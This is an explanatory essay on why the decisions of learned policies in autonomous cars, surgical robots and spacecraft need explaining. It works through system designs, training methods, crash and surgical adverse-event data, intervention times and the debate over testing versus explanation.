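# Why learned decisions in autonomous cars, surgical robots and space robots need explaining

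## How robots make learned decisions and why these are hard to read

Autonomous cars, surgical robots and spacecraft sense their surroundings and act on them, with varying amounts of human help. For decades engineers wrote the rules for such machines by hand, but increasingly a learned policy makes some of their decisions. A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and training sets its constants, which are called parameters or weights. Engineers call such a model opaque because people can observe its outputs but can't tell from its parameters why it produced them.

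Unexplained decisions are a practical worry because these machines can injure people or wreck expensive equipment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a car's decisions should be explainable because, after a crash, regulators and customers want to know whether a bad decision by the vehicle caused it. An explanation here is an account of why a system did one thing rather than another, given to someone who needs to act on it. How hard it is to give one depends a good deal on how the machine makes its decisions.

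### How much is learned, and how much is left to the machine

Driving and surgery both have scales for how much a machine does alone. The driving scale, from the standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the car needs no human anywhere. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, explain that at Level 3 the driver may do something else but must be ready to take over, while from Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, though a Level 4 car is confined to a set area. The surgical scale also has six levels, but people apply it inconsistently. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, holds that surgery has reached Level 4, at which a robot makes decisions under human supervision. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery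 4.0*, give that level to robots that mill bone for joint implants, whereas Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. The level also doesn't indicate whether a robot's decisions were learned. The bone-milling robots cut without a person holding the tool, but they follow a programmed sequence that an engineer can read.

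Learned policies have gone furthest in driverless taxis. The largest operator, Waymo, a sister company of Google, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Surgery is far behind. Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues found among American clearances from 2015 to 2023, 42 worked under the surgeon's continuous control. The regulator recognised machine learning in two, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera and matching the robot's map to the patient's body, and manufacturers advertised it in three more. Those figures end in 2023, but *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the same division of labour in hospitals in September 2026. The robot that removed gallbladders by itself worked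 on tissue outside the body. Spacecraft, including rovers, use learned parts inside conventional flight software that engineers check closely.

### One decision in three designs

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 36 km/h and a woman steps off the kerb. The car should slow down. The design of the software determines what a person could later find out about that decision.

In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate parts that pass readable data to one another. Perception turns the camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, which records the woman as a pedestrian a certain number of metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. Prediction extends her path over the next few seconds and shows that it crosses the car's. The planner compares possible trajectories for the car, each a series of planned positions over the next few seconds, and discards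 those that come too close to her. Control turns the remaining trajectory into pressure on the brakes.

An engineer with the log can check each handover. If the car failed to slow, the log may show that the woman was missing from the object list, that her recorded speed was wrong, that she was predicted to wait at the kerb, or that the planner braked too late. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies this ability to pinpoint the module that malfunctioned as the main advantage of the modular pipeline. But neural networks now dominate tasks such as object detection, as Kuznietsov and colleagues note, so the log may show that the detector missed the woman without showing why.

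Developers have moved away from this design partly because the handovers lose information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that modular systems commonly reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes, and a box cannot record that the woman is looking at her phone. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how errors in perception grow as later stages build on them. Good rules are also hard to write. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company once preferred modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). His claim that modules were easier to debug carries some weight because Tesla has since dropped them.

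An end-to-end model is one network trained to go from sensor data to a planned movement, without hand-designed steps between. The idea dates back to ALVINN, a small network from 1989. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) returned to it at the chipmaker NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their nine-layer network received images from a single front camera and returned one number, the inverse of the turning radius, thirty times a second. It only steered, so it could not have braked for the woman. Many later models return a whole trajectory, $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots$, in which the positions get closer together as the car brakes. At a steady 36 km/h, positions a tenth of a second apart in time are one metre apart on the road.

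The inspector has pixels as the input, a row of shrinking gaps as the output, and many unlabelled values in between. Bojarski and colleagues plotted some of these values as pictures. For an unpaved road, the plots showed the road's outline, which the network had not been explicitly trained to detect. This is decent evidence that the network had learned something sensible. But they also observed no clean break between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that steers. This is the main difficulty in investigating a failure, because there is no single place to check whether the network detected a pedestrian. If the car drives on, the inspector cannot tell from the log whether the network failed to detect the woman or detected her and planned a path through the crossing anyway.

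Commercial systems do not always fit neatly under one label. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that is trained end to end but divided into large parts. One part fuses the sensor signals and produces both a list of objects, which an engineer can read, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer. Another part uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory, which a separate layer then checks. In the case of the woman at the crossing, Waymo's engineers could confirm that she was on the object list, but they could not conclude from the list alone that her entry made the car slow, because the embeddings also fed into the decision.

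Waymo presents the mixture as a safety measure. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has an interest in criticizing its competitors' approach, but the warning is consistent with what Elluswamy said about debugging.

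The newest of the three designs, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in images and text and produces a robot's movements, often with written reasoning. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for robots in general, with a perception part, a "brain" and an action part. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a well-documented driving example. It converts each camera image into tokens, which are small numerical units of data; a picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 of them. A language model takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion, then writes a short text about what the car should do and why. At the crossing, it might write that the car should yield to a pedestrian stepping into its path. A second network, the action decoder, then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values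 for acceleration and curvature. An ordinary formula for vehicle motion converts the pairs into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. In NVIDIA's road tests, the model ran with a delay of 99 milliseconds.

To the inspector, the text seems to provide what the end-to-end model lacked, and Hu and colleagues accordingly call VLAs more interpretable. But the model's design gives some reason for caution. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes an action decoder that draws on the image features as well as the written reasoning, so information about the scene can reach the brakes without passing through the text. The text could mention the woman when the car slowed for a van behind her. It would then be plausible, because it sounds right to a person, but not faithful, because it doesn't name what produced the decision. Only experiments can show whether the text is faithful. The process that produces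 the text is also opaque. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) counts 36 successive processing blocks in the part of the model that writes it.

Language models are also slow. Waymo uses one for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, and leaves split-second control to the faster part of its system. The car may therefore have to brake before the model has produced a sentence about the woman.

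### Where the numbers come from

Engineers train policies in two main ways. Imitation learning has the network copy people. Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016 and paired frames of video with the steering that the driver applied at that instant. For each frame the network proposed a steering value $\hat{s}_i$, and the software compared it with the driver's value $s_i$. Training aimed to make the average squared error as small as possible:

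$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

A procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each parameter in the network slightly to reduce the error. The software makes these changes and moves on to more frames. Copying good driving was not enough, because a network with no examples of recovering from a mistake slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added artificially shifted and rotated views, each with a steering value that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

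According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the weakness of imitation is that no collection of recordings covers everything that can happen on a road. Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, software rewards or penalises the result, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model produces several answers to the same scene, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Training uses the difference from the group's average, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, to make above-average answers more probable. The reward falls when the trajectory strays from the human driver's, leads to a collision or jolts the passengers. Another AI model grades the written reasoning from 0 to 5, and a rule-based check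 adds a point if the manoeuvre in the text matches the trajectory.

Nobody enters the rule "pedestrian, so brake" in either procedure. Bojarski and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted to avoid a collection of "if, then, else" rules. Instead, the network receives many scenes in which people braked, or a penalty after a simulated collision, and any parameter settings that produce the right outputs are acceptable. If people in the recordings nearly always crossed on painted stripes, a network that brakes for stripes would score about as well as one that brakes for people, and nobody could tell the two apart by looking at their weights. The expert systems of early AI, as Kuznietsov and colleagues recall, stored knowledge in defined symbols, and a person could often follow the chain of reasoning from one to the next.

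Learned decisions are harder to read in larger networks. The 2016 steering network had 250,000 parameters. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super*, released in August 2026, has more than a hundred thousand times as many, with 32 billion in its language part and 2.3 billion in its action decoder. Its training data include roughly 115,000 hours of driving video.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems like spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep the system secret, the person trying to understand it may lack technical training, or the system may be hard to understand because of how machine learning models work and the scale at which they operate.

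The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Understanding AI's reporter could learn little about how Waymo's network represents objects because of secrecy, which a court or regulator could overcome by ordering disclosure. A passenger given the source code of a modular planner would probably not understand it, but an expert witness could explain it. NVIDIA has published the weights and code of Alpamayo 2 Super, and the people who built the model have the expertise to study them. They still cannot go through its 34 billion numbers and find the reason a car slowed for a woman at a crossing. The argument for explaining robots' decisions is about this complexity, which would remain even if every company opened its files and every reader were an expert in machine learning.

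## What a wrong decision costs on the road, in surgery and in space

The case for explaining robots' decisions rests on the widely accepted premise that their mistakes are serious. How serious depends on how bad the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it reaches, whether they agreed to the risk, how fast the same fault repeats, and how long anyone has to step in. Some of these factors give a person a use for an explanation, while others are only reasons to drive slower or test longer, so it helps to consider them separately.

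| Part of the cost | Cars | Surgical robots | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | From a scraped bumper to several deaths | From a longer operation to a stroke or death | Usually money and lost science; lives if there is a crew |
| Can anyone undo it? | Damage to vehicles, yes; injuries, only partly | Surgeons can repair some injuries on the spot | Rarely, though a replacement may fly years later |
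| Who is exposed | Passengers and everyone nearby | One patient at a time | The mission's owners and scientists |
| Consent | Passengers choose the ride, pedestrians do not | Patients sign, but may not know what the software does | Owners accept the risk knowingly |
| Repetition | Every car with the same software | Every hospital with the device, one operation at a time | Usually a single craft |
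| Time to step in | A few seconds at most | A fraction of a second near tissue, longer between steps | About 2.6 seconds for a signal to the Moon and back, 6 to 45 minutes for Mars |

### Harm on the road

Under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies that run automated cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A report is due if a system at Level 3 or above was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that caused injury or a certain amount of damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, merged duplicate reports and counted 2,450 crashes from 2021 to August 2026. In 319 of them (13.0%), someone had at least a minor injury or an airbag went off. Including every crash after which a vehicle needed towing would raise the share to 42.9%, but Jang distrusts that figure because operators tow cars that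 cannot resume driving by themselves, even when the damage is slight.

The automated cars probably did not cause most of these crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from the same reporting scheme, up to June 2025. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. The automated car hit the vehicle ahead in twelve, and in six of those a safety driver had already switched the system off. In about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged, the automated car was standing still.

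An official report from October 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a Waymo in Atlanta that had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way along a one-way street. The truck's trailer hit the Waymo as the truck turned, and the passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. The crash counts as harm involving an automated car, though stopping was probably the right decision. A death in Dallas in August 2026 also counts, though another car hit the man first and knocked him into the Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

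This doesn't rule out a fault in the software, because a car that brakes for no good reason can be hit from behind and is then recorded as the vehicle struck. Jang found no sign of such braking in the rear-end crashes, but the operators write the crash descriptions, and their wording can mislead. When Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these descriptions, it recognised only 7 of the 26 in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle.

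Wrong decisions are most likely to be found in the 144 crashes in Wiacek's data in which an automated vehicle drove forward into something and no other moving vehicle was involved. The vehicle hit a stationary object in 111 of these crashes and a pedestrian or animal in 21. A person was driving at impact in 17 of the 144.

A wrong decision by an autonomous car can kill, as it did in 2018 when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The causes of deaths involving driver-assistance systems are harder to establish. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three fatal American crashes in which Tesla had reported that such a system was engaged. The driver is supposed to supervise these systems at all times, so a death may involve a wrong decision by the software, an inattentive driver, or both. The public can't easily tell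 which, because manufacturers may ask NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to keep the description of a crash confidential.

Raw crash counts also need to be read against miles driven, which NHTSA does not require companies to report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives one estimate for Waymo of 648 crashes over roughly 116 million driverless miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. That is one reported crash every 179,000 miles. If Jang's shares apply, most of these crashes were minor.

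### Harm in the operating room

Most injuries from surgical robots have nothing to do with machine learning. With the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, small instruments inside the patient reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports to the American medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for an estimated 15.9 million operations between January 2015 and June 2025. The reports included about 8,800 injuries and 490 deaths, or 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, though a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

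Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) examined causes in more detail in an older study, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, which covered 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. In 1,557 of them, a burnt or broken piece of an instrument had fallen into the patient. Another 1,111 involved electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers, with 193 injuries. In 1,078, instruments moved without a command, failed to respond or otherwise malfunctioned, with 52 injuries and two deaths. The team also read 410 injury reports by hand and attributed 62% to device malfunctions and 7% to mistakes by surgeons or staff. Of 86 reports of deaths, half listed the ordinary risks of surgery as the cause and nearly a third gave no cause.

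Orthopaedic robots show a similar pattern. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found that hardware failure made up 55.7% of the reported adverse events in robotic hip replacement. An engineer can explain a hardware failure, such as a snapped instrument, without interpreting a neural network.

All these figures are probably too low. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated that the FDA had received malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3%.

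Malpractice payments are another measure of severity. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 American malpractice cases, most of which concerned human error, and reports an average payment of about $1.25 million. One patient received a $700,000 settlement after a robot's arm moved spontaneously during a gallbladder removal and cut the liver. Investigators of such an accident now look for a mechanical fault, a software fault or a slip by the surgeon. If a learned policy were moving the arm, they would also have to ask whether the policy had chosen the movement.

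A dispute of roughly this kind is already in court, over a navigation device rather than a robot. The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are in a patient's head during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in roughly the device's first three years, and at least 100 after the change. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly, according to the reports, because the device had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's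 own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

The companies deny that the AI was responsible. Acclarent rejects the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection and that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

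Integra has an interest in saying so, but it has a point about the reports. The FDA warns that they cannot establish blame, and Reuters gives no number of operations for either period, so the rise from eight to 100 may only reflect greater use of the device. Acclarent says the learned part identifies the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the position of the instruments, and a fault in ordinary tracking equipment could also produce a wrong position. A record showing which part of the system was at fault would do much to settle the dispute, and would matter as much to Integra as to the patients.

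### Losses in space

A wrong decision in space usually destroys expensive equipment rather than killing people. NASA's Perseverance rover cost about $2.7 billion, including its first two years or so on Mars. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled with it, cost about $85 million, and no technician can be sent to repair either one.

Onboard decisions have ended missions. In October 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander was descending to Mars under its parachute when a sensor that measures rotation hit the top of its range for about a second. The navigation software combined that reading with its other data and calculated that the lander was below the ground, when it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The software therefore released the parachute, fired the braking engines for about three seconds and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing.

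The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi, which cost about 31 billion yen (roughly $270 million), broke up in orbit in March 2016. Its control system had wrongly calculated that the telescope was rotating and set it spinning while trying to correct this. The thrusters that should have stopped the spin made it worse, because operators had earlier sent them the wrong settings. Japan launched a partial replacement seven years later.

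In May 2021, about 54 seconds into the Ingenuity helicopter's sixth flight, its software lost one navigation image and attached the wrong time to every image after it. The helicopter swung back and forth as it kept correcting for errors that did not exist, but it landed safely within about five metres of its target.

In all three cases the machine acted on a wrong estimate of its own motion or position, and the decision was made by conventional code rather than a trained network. The cases are good evidence that autonomy in space is risky, but they provide little evidence about whether learned autonomy is riskier. Engineers could work out what had happened because they could follow the code step by step.

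### Faults that repeat and people who never agreed

A human driver with a bad habit endangers the people around one car. A fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it. If $N$ cars each meet a certain situation $k$ times a day and the software gets it wrong with probability $p$, the expected number of errors a day is

$$E = Nkp$$

If 3,000 cars each have one encounter a day and handle one encounter in a thousand wrongly, the fleet makes three errors a day, or about 1,100 a year. One driver with the same error rate would make an error about every three years. So a fleet can have fewer crashes overall than human drivers, as Waymo's appears to, and still make one particular error regularly.

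Faults have spread this way. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions that Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars in 2025 over software that made them run into chains, gates and other barriers. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The file covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes, and the petition was still undecided when the agency opened the file in October 2026.

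Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, but only if its engineers have found the cause of the error. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), regulators are examining whether a software fix worked, following continued reports of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

Surgical faults spread more slowly, since each operation involves one patient and a team that may notice, but they do spread. Reuters cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them not robots, to 182 recalls. 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. A spacecraft is often the only one of its kind, so its fault may never recur unless a later mission reuses the software.

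The fields differ just as much in consent. Someone who hails a driverless taxi accepts some risk, but a pedestrian cannot decline it. Surgical patients sign a consent form, and Jacobs argues that they must understand who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable if it goes wrong. They often understand less than that. Keenan and colleagues report that 31.1% of the malpractice cases included a claim of inadequate consent, apparently because patients had not understood the risks or how little experience the surgeon had with the robot. These patients lacked information before the operation about how the surgeon and machine were likely to perform. An explanation of why the arm made a particular movement would not have helped them decide.

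### How long anyone has to step in

For a car, the time available is easiest to see as distance. A car at speed $v$ travels $vt$ while a person takes $t$ seconds to react, and then needs a further $v^2/2a$ to stop if it brakes at a rate $a$:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The average speed limit in the crashes Wiacek studied was 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. At a motorway speed of 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 metres per second. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say a human takeover usually takes a few seconds. If it takes three, the car travels 40 metres in the city or 94 on the motorway before the person has control. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, adds 13 metres in the city or 70 on the motorway. The person would also have to read any sentence about the car's decision within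 those three seconds.

Often there is even less time. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car. According to the company's account, reported by CBS News, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, who suffered minor injuries. Slowing that much takes 0.7 seconds at the braking rate above. Because a car's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed, braking removed about seven-eighths of that energy. No passenger could have done anything useful in that time, even with an explanation.

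Distances in surgery are far smaller. An instrument 5 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 20 millimetres per second reaches it in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal. Tissue stretches before it tears, so the surgeon may have slightly longer. At 2 millimetres per second, the surgeon would have two and a half seconds, which is enough to hit a stop button but hardly enough to assess the robot's reason for the movement.

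Surgery, however, has natural pauses. A robot can hold still before it clips or cuts, and the surgeon can take over for the rest of the operation. In 780 of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, surgical teams switched from the robot to another technique. If a robot showed which duct it was about to clip and why, the surgeon could check its choice before it clipped the duct.

In space, the speed of light limits how quickly people on Earth can respond to a wrong decision. The Moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds each way. Mars is between roughly 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes, and a question and its answer take twice that. Schiaparelli's descent to Mars was meant to last just under six minutes, but its signal needed nearly ten to reach Earth, so the lander had crashed before anyone could have learned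 that it had entered the atmosphere.

A rover on the same planet allows more time for decisions. Perseverance moves at no more than about 4.2 centimetres per second, so it would cover between 15 and 112 metres during one exchange with Earth. It can also stop and wait while its operators spend hours on a decision, if they think it worthwhile, which no driver or surgeon can do in the middle of a manoeuvre.

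In April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace crossed the rim of a lunar crater, and its measured height jumped by about three kilometres. The software treated the correct radar reading as a fault and ignored it. The lander slowed almost to a standstill about five kilometres up, as if it were about to touch down, and kept sinking slowly until its fuel ran out. A signal could have travelled to Earth and back many times during that descent, so a controller who knew that the software had rejected the radar reading, and why, might have had a chance to object.

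### Which costs make an explanation worth having

The records support the premise that robots' errors have serious consequences, but most of the documented harm comes from other drivers, broken parts, conventional code and human mistakes. Learned decisions have had few opportunities to cause harm in surgery or space, and where they may have caused some, as with TruDi, their role can't be determined from the reports. The case for explaining them therefore depends more on the harm they could do as they become more common than on the harm recorded so far.

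Severity and permanence, which sound like the best reasons to demand an explanation, are mainly reasons for caution. If a mistake could kill someone, engineers can lower the speed, leave a wider margin around arteries or make the robot stop when its sensors disagree. These measures work even if nobody knows why the robot erred. Severity raises the value of an explanation only when the explanation can prevent a further error. That value is roughly

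$$V = E \times h \times q$$

where $E$ is the number of future errors of the same kind, $h$ is the average harm from each, and $q$ is the share that engineers can prevent only by knowing the cause. In the imaginary fleet with 1,100 errors a year, an explanation that prevented half of them would be worth about $550,000 a year even if each did only $1,000 of damage. For a fault that could never recur, $V$ would be zero however terrible the first accident had been, although the victim's family and a court might still want to know why it happened.

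The strongest practical reason to explain a learned decision is therefore that it may be repeated, and this applies most to cars. When an explanation can help depends on how much time there is to act. If a car is about to hit a child or a lander is falling towards Mars, an explanation can only help engineers afterwards, and the machine needs reliable automatic responses in the meantime. A surgeon waiting for the robot's next cut, or an operator with a parked rover, can use an explanation before anything goes wrong.

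## Whether testing and safeguards could replace explanation

An explanation is one way of dealing with a robot's errors. Developers can also test the robot for a long time and fit safeguards around it, and if both are good enough, perhaps nobody needs to know why a learned policy brakes or cuts. The argument that testing and safeguards would have to defeat runs as follows:

1. Errors by cars, surgical robots and spacecraft are costly.
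2. Some errors will happen after release, however carefully the developers test.
3. The learned policy behind the decisions is opaque.
4. Without knowing why the policy acts as it does, people cannot predict its errors, repair them or answer for them.
5. Therefore its decisions need explaining.

Almost everyone agrees that some errors will get through. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that training data can have gaps, that training twice on the same data can produce different networks, and that the error rate developers measure may not hold on the road.

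The fourth premise is the weak one. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, supports it with the example of a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it. Investigators cannot find out why it stopped. But the warehouse could respond to the error without explaining it, by counting such stops and deciding that the rate is tolerable, retraining the network until the stops cease, or compensating the worker.

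### The case for a proven record

Philosophers and doctors have developed the objection mostly with medical software in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so evidence of accuracy can matter more than an account of the mechanism. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can precede sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

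Records can also be misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The team feared that the networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them. More testing on patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

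London's defenders can reply that nobody had tested the networks on what happens to asthmatic patients whom a hospital sends home, which was the question that mattered. That is fair, but nobody thought to ask that question until somebody noticed the odd rule.

Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and that there are usually other ways to achieve it. Someone who suspects a model of bias can compare its results for different groups without looking inside it, and a city worried about wheelchair users can require road tests with wheelchairs. This approach works well when someone already suspects a particular problem, but it is less helpful against errors nobody has imagined.

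Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on what a decision does to people, so it makes no sense to demand explanations from every system that uses machine learning. He also argues that people can judge a decision by its reasons only if they know which reasons are acceptable, and if they know that, they could write the rules themselves and do without machine learning.

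This problem is less serious for robots than it looks, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing a good rule. Anyone can see that a car should not brake for the painted stripes of a crossing while ignoring the person on them, even though nobody has managed to define what a person looks like in terms of pixels.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raise a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that existing techniques can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient and may give doctors false confidence, so hospitals should insist on thorough validation instead. If they are right, people may well need explanations that existing techniques can't provide. Better techniques could overturn this argument but not London's, which doesn't depend on how well the techniques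 work.

### How much testing is enough

A record without failures is only as good as its length. Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance $F$ of a death. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $F$, an operator must drive so far that a fleet with rate $F$ would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

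$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $F$ was $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ came to 275 million miles. Any death along the way raises the requirement. The same method, with the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for counts of rare events, gives these distances:

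| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, an operator would need data that included about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

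Autonomous surgery has far fewer trials by comparison. The robot that removed gallbladders by itself completed all eight of its operations, but a robot that fails in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of doing the same, because $(1-0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% by the same standard would take 298 successes in a row. American reports include 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations with the da Vinci robot, and an autonomous robot would need about 97,000 operations without a death to show that it did no worse. These figures assume that each operation is an independent trial on a typical patient.

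### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo is the only robotaxi operator in America whose published mileage comes close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, roughly 17 million miles a month, the fleet would have passed the threshold in early July. Sundar Pichai, the head of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, put the total above 300 million in late October, according to a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

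So Waymo has driven the distance RAND calculated, but the calculation also requires that nobody died. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a man. The other was the Dallas death in August 2026 that CBS News reported, in which another car hit the man first.

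The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include both deaths involving Waymo's cars, even though the cars don't seem to have caused either. Two deaths in 300 million miles is a rate of 0.67, which is better than the human average, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.1, nearly twice that average. Leaving both deaths out would lower the limit to 1.0, just below the human average, but then the human figure should also leave out deaths for which the driver was blameless.

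RAND's benchmark is also rough because it covers the whole country, including motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo has mostly driven on city streets. It counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved, which is unfair to Waymo because a fleet has to record every fatal crash that any of its cars is part of. Waymo acknowledges on its safety page that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

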